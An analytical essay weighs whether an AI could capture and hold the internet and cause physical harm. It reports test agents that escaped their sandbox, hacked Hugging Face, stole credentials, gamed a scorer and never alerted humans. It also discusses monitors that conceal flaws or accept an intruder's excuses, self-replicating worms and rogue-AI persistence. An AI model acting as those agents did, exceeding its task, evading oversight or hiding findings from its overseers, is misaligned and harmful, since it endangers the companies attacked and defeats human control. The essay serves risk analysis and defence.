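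Agents looking for clues about the scorer turned to Hugging Face, which hosts data from tests like this one. They reached the internet through another flaw in Artifactory that nobody had known about, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next morning an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's computers reveal some of their files. By the afternoon agents were running commands there. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part over the whole period. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator's rights in several groups of machines. Altogether they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of code.

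At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its records contain about 17,600 actions by the intruders, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

OpenAI still hadn't connected its own agents with the attack, and some of the agents kept breaking into the company's systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An alarm on 19 July finally led to an investigation. The next day, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI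 stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and on 21 July announced its role in the attack.

The incident is stronger evidence for P1 than any score on a cyber range. The agents got deep into the network of a real company, Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it, and they did so partly through flaws that its defenders didn't know about. Hugging Face removed them two days after they entered its production systems. But most of the group had already stopped by then, so the removal is weak evidence of how the company would have coped with all 700.

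### How far to trust the accounts

An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) agreed that disclosures like OpenAI's could partly be meant to show off how advanced a company's models are. The interviewee added that a minority of security researchers distrust such disclosures because the public can't check whether the incidents happened. That suspicion is reasonable in general but doesn't fit this case well, because Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

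The independent investigation had limits too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only part of the period, so the earlier training incidents and the later break-ins at OpenAI were outside their scope. They worked at the company for six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

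Other organisations besides OpenAI have had such incidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during tests. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that the testing company Irregular and AISI had had similar incidents in the past year or so.

### A devoted collective or badly secured tests

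Amodei thinks the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets nobody had assigned them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. He fears that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could capture the internet.

The messages support part of this description. One agent became a sort of project manager and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents recruited others to run risky experiments that might keep the recruits from completing their own tasks. In one case the recruiter told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Agents also shared discoveries that didn't raise their own scores, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents that took from the group without contributing.

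The sacrifices look less fanatical given that many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen a calculated flag and believed that the imaginary scorer would disqualify them for it. One of them, with plenty of its budget left, hesitated, then noted that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was "rational". Another agent had prepared an experiment on the scorer but deleted it minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its own task was too high.

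The investigators also had an AI model classify the written reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and none of these categories involves power over people.

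Saxe mainly blames the laboratories. He describes people working sixty-hour weeks under pressure to release models, with the security habits of a graduate students' computer lab. He thinks basic, well-known precautions, such as better sandboxes and people watching for misbehaviour, would have stopped these incidents. OpenAI's own timeline largely supports him. The company's tools raised alarms, but staff who saw the first one let the test continue, and the managers responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise that agents were coordinating.

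However, better habits would not have removed the agents' tendency to behave this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and the company's technical report traces the problem to training. The model behind most of the attack had learned to be persistent and to work with other agents. Training had also sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which made it more likely to do so again. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and received full credit.

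The two explanations are compatible. Training gave the agents the habit of looking for a way out, and lax security let them out. The explanations differ more in what they imply about the future. If the main problem is lax security, laboratories can fix much of it soon with methods they already have. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But Saxe himself expects today's precautions to be inadequate within a year if progress continues. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more worried. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

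Amodei is right that a more capable group with the same habits could do far more damage. But the incident gives little reason to think such a group would want to keep control of anything once it had its score. It does show that agents can organise a large attack without a human leader, which matters for P1.

### When more effort helps the defender

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or undoing the attack. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argue that this balance would often change even if attackers and defenders got equally good AI. When both sides invest more, the extra effort may first help attackers and later help defenders. In a land war, for example, a small army can't guard all of a long border, so an equally small invading army can go through a gap. If both armies are large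 enough, the defenders can guard the whole border.

Finding flaws in software can follow the same pattern. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders search independently and each find a share *f* of them. Attackers then find 100·*f* flaws. Defenders have found and fixed the same share *f* of those, so attackers are left with 100·*f*·(1 − *f*) that still work.

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds a tenth of them, attackers find 10 and defenders have fixed one of those, so attackers can still use 9. If each side finds half, attackers can use 25, and if each finds 99 per cent, they can use about 1. Better tools for both sides therefore leave attackers with more usable flaws until each side finds half of them, and with fewer after that.

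The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently matters because, if both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. This helps defenders if they search first, which a software company can do by checking its program before releasing it. If attackers search first, they can use a flaw until the company finds and fixes it.

Even one remaining flaw can be enough to get in. When both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, attackers have about one left to use on average, and the chance that they have at least one is about 63 per cent. When both find 99.9 per cent, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. Defenders therefore need to find very nearly every flaw, or limit what an intruder can do with one. Based on its own experience, OpenAI recommends the second approach, advising companies to use several independent barriers so that an attacker who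 gets past one still faces the others.

### Machines that nobody updates

The calculation also assumes that a fix reaches every machine as soon as it exists, but the owner has to install it, and many owners take months or never do. Attackers who know about the flaw can still exploit it on those machines, even if the software company fixed it long ago.

The table shows how many flaws attackers can use on a machine that gets every fix, on a machine that gets none, and on the average machine if one in five gets none.

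| Share of flaws each side finds | Machine with every fix | Machine with no fixes | Average if one in five gets none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 20.6 |

With one machine in five unpatched, better tools on both sides still eventually help defenders, but much less. Attackers have about 21 usable flaws on the average machine instead of 1. If half of all machines were unpatched, every improvement in both sides' tools would help attackers.

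The table still makes defenders look safer than they are, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a fixed program and learn about flaws they hadn't found. Suppose again that each side finds half of the 100 flaws. Attackers know about their own 50, and the fixes reveal another 25 that only the defenders had found. Attackers can use all 75 on a machine without the fixes.

OpenAI itself was late with a fix during its own security tests. On 19 July, agents noticed that the machine running their testing environment had a recently announced flaw in Linux, its operating system. They downloaded a published exploit, adapted it, and gained full control of the machine. A small hospital will often be even later with fixes. Saxe points out that some banks and technology companies have hundreds of people working on security, while a regional group of hospitals may have one IT worker and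 another who has picked up some security on the job.

AI could make the delay worse by finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Anthropic said it had found thousands of zero-days with Mythos Preview, and that 99 per cent of them remained undefended when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Software makers need time to write fixes, so a high figure is unsurprising so soon after the discoveries. How fast it fell afterwards would be more informative.

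### Whether AI has favoured defenders so far

Saxe thinks AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far. He says defenders have used it to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, including thousands at Google, apparently in its Chrome browser. Attackers still mostly trick people or use flaws that are already public, and don't rely on AI to find new ones. He also expects AI to be very good at watching networks. Even the largest technology companies have only dozens of people following up suspicious activity, and tens of thousands of AI agents could do this around the clock.

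Saxe gives good evidence about companies that write and update their own software, but weaker evidence about everyone else. The number of flaws that software makers have fixed doesn't show how many machines have received the fixes, and the attackers he describes exploit publicly known flaws on machines that haven't. The lack of dramatic AI attacks by criminals may also be temporary. Saxe says a ransomware gang has no reason to adopt AI faster than a consulting firm, and that policymakers should be ready for cybercrime to get much worse. He thinks defenders could in principle end up in a much better position, but that getting there will be slow.

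Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, worries about how many people can now carry out cyberattacks. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He calls the claim partly bravado, but they did have rare skills. Attackers without such skills, known as script kiddies, could only run tools that others had written. With current AI models, someone who understands little about computers can give a program few detailed instructions and have it break into networks, steal data and destroy systems. For example, Anthropic's engineers described how colleagues with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way into a system and had a working exploit the next morning.

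Schneier also warned in his 2021 essay on AI hackers that computers can do in days, or even seconds, work that takes people months. Speed matters most when defenders rely on people to approve each response. At Hugging Face, agents went from access to one machine to administrator rights in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. At OpenAI, the alarm that led to the discovery of the agents came eleven days after the first message on the new board.

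Saxe and Schneier disagree less than it appears. Saxe describes who has benefited so far, while Schneier describes what an attacker can do to an unprepared target. Schneier also thinks that any solution will involve AI on the defenders' side. Together, their arguments suggest that the gap between well-defended and badly defended organisations will grow. For example, a hospital with two IT workers may become easier to attack even as a browser maker becomes more secure by running every available tool on its code.

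That is bad for hospitals, but the evidence shows only that current models can break into many poorly defended systems and some fairly well-defended ones, often quickly. This falls short of P1, which requires an AI to get into almost any system, including those of the browser maker, the large banks and the armed forces. Saxe adds that the models can now carry out an entire attack but can't yet do it very stealthily, although he thinks that might change in a year. An AI that was noticed everywhere would have to act faster than a great many defenders at the same time.

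### If defenders can't trust their own AI

The argument that defenders can keep up depends on their AI doing what they ask. If it doesn't, using more of it could make them less safe. An AI that searches a company's code for flaws learns where they are, and one that monitors the company's network can decide which alarms people see.

Suppose that attackers and defenders each find 99 per cent of the flaws, but the defenders' AI conceals a tenth of what it finds. The defenders then fix only about 89 per cent, which leaves attackers with about 11 of every 100 flaws instead of 1. The defenders would probably not notice, because they would still be fixing more flaws than ever before. If the attacker were another copy of the same model, it might also be able to predict which flaws the first copy would conceal.

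The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a similar problem. They had six days to study about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to use agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they say they can't rule that out and aren't confident they would have noticed.

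The investigators did catch the model being too generous to an attacker. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed this failed to make clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, since the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board. The investigators found that the model often simply adopted the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about, so it needn't have been deliberately protecting the attacker. But for a security team, a monitor that accepts an intruder's excuses is nearly as harmful as one that is on the intruder's side.

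Adding more AI monitors might not help either. If three monitors run on the same model and share its blind spots, an attack that gets past one will probably get past all three. Defenders could use models from different developers, plant flaws in their own code to see whether the AI reports them, or have people check a random sample of the AI's work. Each of these would catch carelessness more easily than deliberate deception, because an AI that recognised a planted flaw could report it and still conceal real ones.

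Karnofsky's worry that many AIs might side with the attacker is an extreme case of this. Nothing in the July incident shows that models in general conspire against people. The agents' attempts to falsify records were aimed at the automated scorer, and at least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. But in the published accounts no agent alerted a human, and hundreds joined the attack even though they had described it in their reasoning as outside their task. A company that planned to defend itself with thousands of similar agents would need some reason to expect them to report a message from an intruder asking for their help.

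## Could an AI seize the internet and keep it?

P2 is the premise that an AI can keep what it takes, including the compute it runs on. The best-known claim that this could happen soon is Amodei's warning about a botnet, which he published on 12 September 2026 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

Amodei imagines a swarm of agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face but about as misaligned. He worries that it might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027). He thinks the botnet might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage could keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards.

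This is a claim about what a swarm could do if it existed, so an uneventful 2027 wouldn't refute it. Amodei doesn't say in that passage how many machines would count as the entire internet, or how long a botnet must last to be persistent. Sabin noted that he gave few specifics about how this would happen. Read literally, the claim covers billions of devices, including those of banks and armies, but a weaker reading is that the swarm would hold enough machines to disrupt the internet at any time.

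His damage estimate is high by past standards. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, a malicious program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, at more than $10 billion, and people often call it the most expensive cyberattack in history. Still, $300 billion would be less than 0.3 per cent of what the world produces in a year. The world economy shrank by about 3 per cent during the pandemic in 2020, but governments stayed in charge.

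Security practitioners disagreed about the warning. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. Dhamani considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, and expensive even for AI agents. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots without having to show how they would become reality. The more detailed objections concern the internet's structure and the computing power an AI needs.

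### No central switch

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet's structure makes it hard to seize, because nobody can turn it all off from one place and its machines don't all run the same operating system. It consists of many separate networks, connected by millions of routers from different manufacturers that run different operating systems. An exploit for one kind of router usually fails on another, and if some routers stop working, the others can often send traffic around them.

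He is right about the routers, but much of the software that runs on top of them is less diverse. In November 2026, researchers announced two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. The security firm Calif had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, had found both independently. American agencies told organisations to install the fix immediately or take their systems offline. An attacker who had found the flaws first could have tried them on a large part of the web before a fix existed.

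An attacker could also get around the diversity by breaking into a company that many others rely on. Madduluri thinks agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024, a faulty update from one such provider, the security firm CrowdStrike, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, even though CrowdStrike withdrew it within about an hour and a half.

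However, 8.5 million was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, and a crashed computer is no use to a botnet. An attacker who controlled such an update could instead install malware that left the computers running, but would have to hide it from CrowdStrike and thousands of its customers. Shared software therefore makes it much easier to break into many machines at once than Misra's answer suggests. It is less helpful for keeping control of them, because the provider can also send a fix to all its customers at once.

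The attacker also needs a working internet. A botnet can flood a target with so much traffic that nobody else can reach it. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the operators of the botnet Aisuru, which had at least 700,000 devices, showed that they could send nearly 30 terabits per second, far more than most internet destinations can withstand. The attacks also disrupted American internet providers whose customers' devices were part of the botnet. But an attacker that jammed the whole internet would lose contact with its own machines. It could threaten to jam the network, or jam it for a few hours, but it couldn't keep it jammed and still control those machines.

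Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". That is a good reason to take Amodei's warning seriously, even if his wording is too strong. But P2 also requires the attacker to keep what it captures.

### Where the AI itself would run

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a shortage of computing power makes the scenario unrealistic for now. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, he said the smartest current models need massive data centres just to run, and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made a related point to Sabin. An ordinary botnet costs its operators little once it is running, but an AI swarm constantly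 needs a model and processors. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and cut it off. Attackers can avoid this by using a model that anyone can download, but they still have to pay for processors.

An AI could control many machines that it doesn't run on. Controlling a security camera takes only a small program that waits for instructions, so an AI running on a few servers could control millions of cameras without running any part of itself on them. A shortage of processors therefore doesn't directly limit the size of the botnet. But it does limit where the AI can run, and if people find and switch off those few servers, the cameras will stop receiving instructions.

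An AI might need only a few servers to run, by a rough calculation. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and a computer has to keep them in fast memory to run it. If a model has 1.05 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, they need about 1,050 gigabytes. A common type of data-centre processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 14 of them. A good home graphics card has 24 gigabytes, so it would need at least 44 of those.

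| Model | Memory at 8 bits per parameter | 80 GB processors | 24 GB home cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion parameters | 1,050 GB | 14 | 44 |
| 744 billion | 744 GB | 10 | 31 |
| 26 billion | 26 GB | 1 | 2 |
| 9 billion | 9 GB | 1 | 1 |

These are minimum figures, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. But engineers can often halve the memory the parameters need by storing each one in 4 bits, with some loss of quality.

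Fourteen processors would fit in two eight-processor servers, which is far from a massive data centre. A data centre with 100,000 processors would have room for about 7,000 copies of the model, and each copy can serve many agents at once. Thickstun's objection is much stronger for home computers. Someone could link 44 graphics cards in 44 houses, but the cards would have to exchange data over the internet for every word fragment the model produced, so the model would run extremely slowly.

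The AI would therefore look for servers in data centres. Aguirre replies to Thickstun that it could rent them, with its own or stolen money, or run on them without the customer noticing. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each processor, two servers would cost about $420,000 a year, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. But renters usually need a means of payment and sometimes have to prove their identity. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report, describes both as significant obstacles for an AI without human helpers.

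The AI would also have to copy its parameters. Copying 1,050 gigabytes takes a little over two hours on a connection of one gigabit per second, and nearly five days on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. A developer that watches for unusually large transfers has a fair chance of noticing. An AI whose developer has already published its parameters doesn't face this obstacle, because it can download them.

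Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorized copying might be more feasible inside an AI company, which already has the processors and software to run large models. The July incident makes this plausible, since OpenAI took days to connect its own agents with the attack. But if the developer found an AI hiding there, it could turn off the machines.

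### Running on television boxes

An AI could do without data centres if a small enough model were good enough at hacking. A month after Amodei's essay, two researchers at his company tested how close models are to this. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), their work appears to be the first attempt to explain how Amodei's scenario might happen.

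In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider an AI worm that carries a model's parameters from one device to the next and runs the model on the devices it captures. They think small models may be months away from doing this on cheap devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android television boxes. Such a worm would be hard to shut down because it would have no central machine to turn off, but the number of captured devices might take days to double.

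The researchers tested parts of this separately, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives many of the details. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get itself or a similar model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. In another, they ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 linked television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. At that speed, they would need about eight years to get through the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt at its simulated company network. The true figure would be lower because models read faster than they write.

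The third experiment used eight simulated Android devices on a network. Each had an open developer port that let anyone in without a password. An AI agent started on one device and had to reach the others, copy files to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters that anyone can download, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

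But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate, much larger server and installed a model with 8 billion parameters on the devices instead of copying itself. None of the smaller downloadable models that the researchers tried could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The experiment therefore showed that a large model on a server can spread a small one across devices that have no password, but not that the small one could then keep spreading on its own, as a worm without a data centre would have to.

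Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to be as capable as GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, if such models keep improving at their past rate. That is plausible, since small models have repeatedly caught up with older, larger ones. However, the projection relies on an index of general ability, and a model could match GLM-5.2 on that index and still make too many mistakes over a long sequence of steps. Anthropic sells access to models it doesn't publish, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about models that anyone can download, but this matters less than the fact that the experiments are specific enough for others to repeat.

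Speed is a bigger problem for the worm. Using the boxes' measured speed, the researchers estimate that a 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new device, and the 26-billion-parameter one 71 to 150 hours. Ordinary worms can infect a vulnerable machine in seconds. Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up two million devices at 28 hours each would take around 6,300 years of agents' work, but a growing number of agents would share that work. Reaching two million devices from one takes 21 doublings. If each doubling took three days, the worm would get there in about nine weeks, provided that it never ran out of vulnerable devices and nobody removed it.

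Even two million devices, fewer than the botnet Kimwolf had at its peak, would give the AI little computing power. Anthropic estimates that about two million television boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, using 15 boxes per copy, but their total output would equal that of only about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre processor. Forty H100s fit in five servers and, at $3 an hour per processor, would cost less than $3,000 a day to rent. The only good reason for an AI to move to television boxes would be that they are harder to switch off.

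An AI therefore has to choose between being capable and being hard to find. It can run a strong model on rented servers, but then it depends on a few companies that can cut it off. If it runs on household devices instead, it is difficult to remove, but slow and not very clever. It could also use a strong model on servers to direct ordinary malicious software on millions of devices, and keep small models in reserve. The small models might survive the loss of the servers, but they would be much worse at breaking into protected systems.

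Small models have improved fast, and further improvement would ease this trade-off. Nobody knows whether a model of 26 billion parameters could hack as well as the best models of 2026, but one that did would run on a single data-centre processor or two home graphics cards. Millions of people own such cards, so Thickstun's objection would then have little force.

### Tests of self-replication

Thickstun told Gulf News that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were evidence that these models could copy themselves to other systems. Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had already found some, as Euronews (2026) reported in May 2026. Its researchers had models break into computers, set up working copies of themselves and use those to attack more machines. Within 12 months, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per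 cent and that of OpenAI's from 0 to 33 per cent, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

The researchers deliberately put flaws in the target computers, so the results show that the models can carry out the sequence of steps, but not how often they would find a way into a real company. One expert told Live Science that criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than a model roaming the internet.

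Xudong Pan and his colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether 32 models would choose to copy themselves. Eleven did so after receiving instructions such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). An instruction like that nearly asks for the behaviour, so the study gives little reason to think that models would do it unprompted. It is better evidence that some models are able to copy themselves, and a person who wanted to release one would only have to give it a similar instruction.

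UK AISI's tests cover more of what P2 requires. AISI lists four things an AI would need to do: obtain its own parameters, get itself running on new machines, acquire money or compute, and keep its access for long periods without people regaining control. Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, 86 tasks that test these abilities separately. For example, a model might have to set up a bitcoin wallet and send a payment. The five models they tested in 2025 posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving quickly. They were good at obtaining compute from cloud providers, and worse at passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods.

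Those models are old, and the later Palisade results suggest that copying has become much easier. Persistence is harder to test. A researcher can check in an afternoon whether a copy has started, but to find out whether it would survive for six months while people tried to remove it, they would have to release it or run a very large simulation with real defenders.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Elizabeth Barnes of METR reasoned about what would limit a population of AIs that had escaped and could do most remote work. They found no decisive barrier to its becoming very large. The AIs could earn money through online fraud, buy processors with it, and spread these over many small, hidden sites that the authorities would struggle to find. This is a serious reply to the claim that a shortage of compute will keep rogue AIs in check. But much of the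 argument depends on fraud and buying hardware, so it supports P2 mainly if "hacking alone" is read broadly. It also assumes that the AIs already have the difficult skills this plan would require.

Some agents wouldn't need to copy a model to spread. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, discusses agents like OpenClaw. A small set of text files defines such an agent's character and aims, while an outside company's model does its thinking. The agent can reproduce by copying the files to another computer and connecting them to any model service. The essay considers these agents unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but expects that they could spread like computer viruses and be about as hard to eradicate. A model's provider can cut them off once it recognises them, which is the leash that Lee describes, but this might take a long time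 if an agent had stolen access to thousands of customers' accounts.

### What earlier worms and botnets left behind

People have dealt with fast-spreading software since 1988, when a student, Robert Morris, released a worm that infected perhaps a tenth of the computers on the internet. The figures below are common estimates, most of them rough.

| Program | Machines reached | How people contained it | What remained |
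|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 | Programmers analysed it and shared fixes within days | Almost nothing |
| Conficker, 2008 | Around 10 million | Defenders blocked most of its instructions within months | About 400,000 infected machines in 2015 |
| Mirai, 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | It shrank over months, and its authors pleaded guilty in 2017 | Its code, which other criminals still use |
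| NotPetya, 2017 | Tens of thousands at least | It largely stopped spreading within a day or so, and repairs took weeks | Destroyed data, but no control |

The Conficker worm is the most useful comparison for P2, because it held the most machines for the longest time. About a month before it appeared, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used, but many owners hadn't installed it. Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of web addresses and checked them for new instructions. Security researchers worked out how the worm made the list, calculated the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them before its operators could use them. Hundreds of thousands of computers stayed infected for years, but they mostly did nothing, because the operators had lost most of their control over them.

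None of these programs could change its methods without a human. When defenders understood Conficker's list of addresses, its operators had to write a new version and get it to the infected machines. An AI could do this much faster. The security company Trend Micro studied a Russian-speaking criminal who used AI to move a live botnet's control server in six minutes. He did only 11 per cent of the work himself. The whole control system fitted into three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes. Defenders achieve little by seizing a server like that if its replacement is running a few minutes later.

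Other hackers can also take over a botnet's machines after its operator is stopped. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running a botnet, and specialists then saw up to 95,000 of its machines quickly join another one, according to TechSpot's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*. The devices still had the flaws that had let the first operator in.

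This history supports part of what Amodei fears. Somebody has held millions of machines at once for months without AI, and an AI that adapted to each countermeasure could probably hold them for longer. But the owners of most of those machines had neglected them. If the internet connects 10 billion devices, which is a low guess, Conficker held about one in a thousand. Aguirre compares rogue AI systems to an invasive species that displaces what was there before, and concludes that AI could "in principle" take over the internet. The comparison fits persistence well, since people have failed to get rid of rats for centuries, but it fits a takeover less well, because rats live in cities without controlling them.

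### Getting rid of it

An AI worm that had spread to millions of devices would keep growing only if each copy made, on average, more than one new copy before it was removed. If a copy needs three days to make another and survives for six days on average, it makes two copies in its lifetime, and the worm grows. If defenders reduce its average life to two days, it makes only two-thirds of a copy on average, and the worm dies out. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the worm makes new ones. This is much easier when each new copy takes days to make than when it takes seconds.

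If defenders stopped with one working copy left and the devices still vulnerable, the worm could be back at two million in nine weeks. Patching therefore matters more than cleaning, because a device with its flaw fixed can't be captured again in the same way, though an AI may find another. Many cheap devices never get fixes, so the practical remedy is for owners to unplug them or for internet providers to block their connections. The AI worm would at least be easy to notice, because it has to move files of several gigabytes between devices that normally send very little.

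Owners rarely know that their television box belongs to a botnet, so somebody else has to organise the clean-up. Akamai, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, helped with the March 2026 operation against the four botnets described earlier. It says its part, gathering information and disrupting the control servers, began in late 2025, so the preparation took months. *Zero Botnets*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that companies and nonprofits can't clear the internet of botnets without governments. It cites an earlier proposal to make states responsible for the harm that botnets inside their borders do to others. A state that refused to cooperate would give an AI somewhere to stay. Thickstun likewise worries about copies of an AI turning up in Russia after people elsewhere have shut theirs down.

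The strong models in data centres need a different response. A cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes if it knows which account the AI is using. If it doesn't, it could search its records for customers who run large models without a clear business, or demand proof of identity from all of them. Shutting down a whole data centre would be quicker but much more disruptive, because hospitals, shops and government offices may rely on it. That would partly protect an AI that had spread across ordinary customers' servers, since every hour without those servers would harm the people trying to remove it.

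Governments can also disconnect a network. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to shut down during mass protests, and nearly all of Egypt was offline for about five days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million, and an economy that takes most payments electronically would lose far more. Disconnecting a country would stop an AI from sending orders to machines there from abroad. It wouldn't remove copies of the model already inside the country, which could keep working on the local network.

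Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, considered three even more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): shutting down the global internet, releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computers, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics. He found none of them very promising. A pulse strong enough to disable the AI would also disable much of what people depend on, and the hunting programs might get out of control too.

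Vermeer was considering an AI that had already spread worldwide and nobody could remove by ordinary means, so his pessimism doesn't apply to a slow worm on television boxes. It does show why the early weeks would matter, when the AI still depended on a few dozen servers and people could remove it by closing some accounts. Once it was on machines in every country, even a global shutdown would only give people time to fix them, and any they missed could be infected again when the network came back.

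## How far hacking reaches into the physical world

P3 is the premise that an AI can use the systems it controls to cause decisive physical effects, such as a blackout across a continent. Hackers have cut off electricity and wrecked machinery, so the premise has some support. But the blackouts were small and short, and the best-known attack on machinery took years to prepare.

### Why breaking a machine is harder than breaking in

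Suppose an attacker controls the computer that operates a valve in a chemical plant. Closing the valve might do nothing, stop production for an hour or burst a pipe, depending on what is in the pipe, how hot it is and which other valves are open. The control screen may label it only "valve 14". To cause serious damage on purpose, the attacker has to understand the plant about as well as its engineers do.

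Many plants also have safety equipment that works separately from the main controls. Some of it has no software, such as a relief valve held shut by a spring that gives way when the pressure gets too high. Other safety equipment is electronic, and hackers have reached it. In 2017, intruders got into the emergency shutdown controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They made a mistake that triggered a shutdown, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

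Attackers who understand a machine can destroy it. In a 2007 test known as Aurora, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it at the wrong moments. But they owned the generator, knew exactly how it worked, and had nobody trying to stop them.

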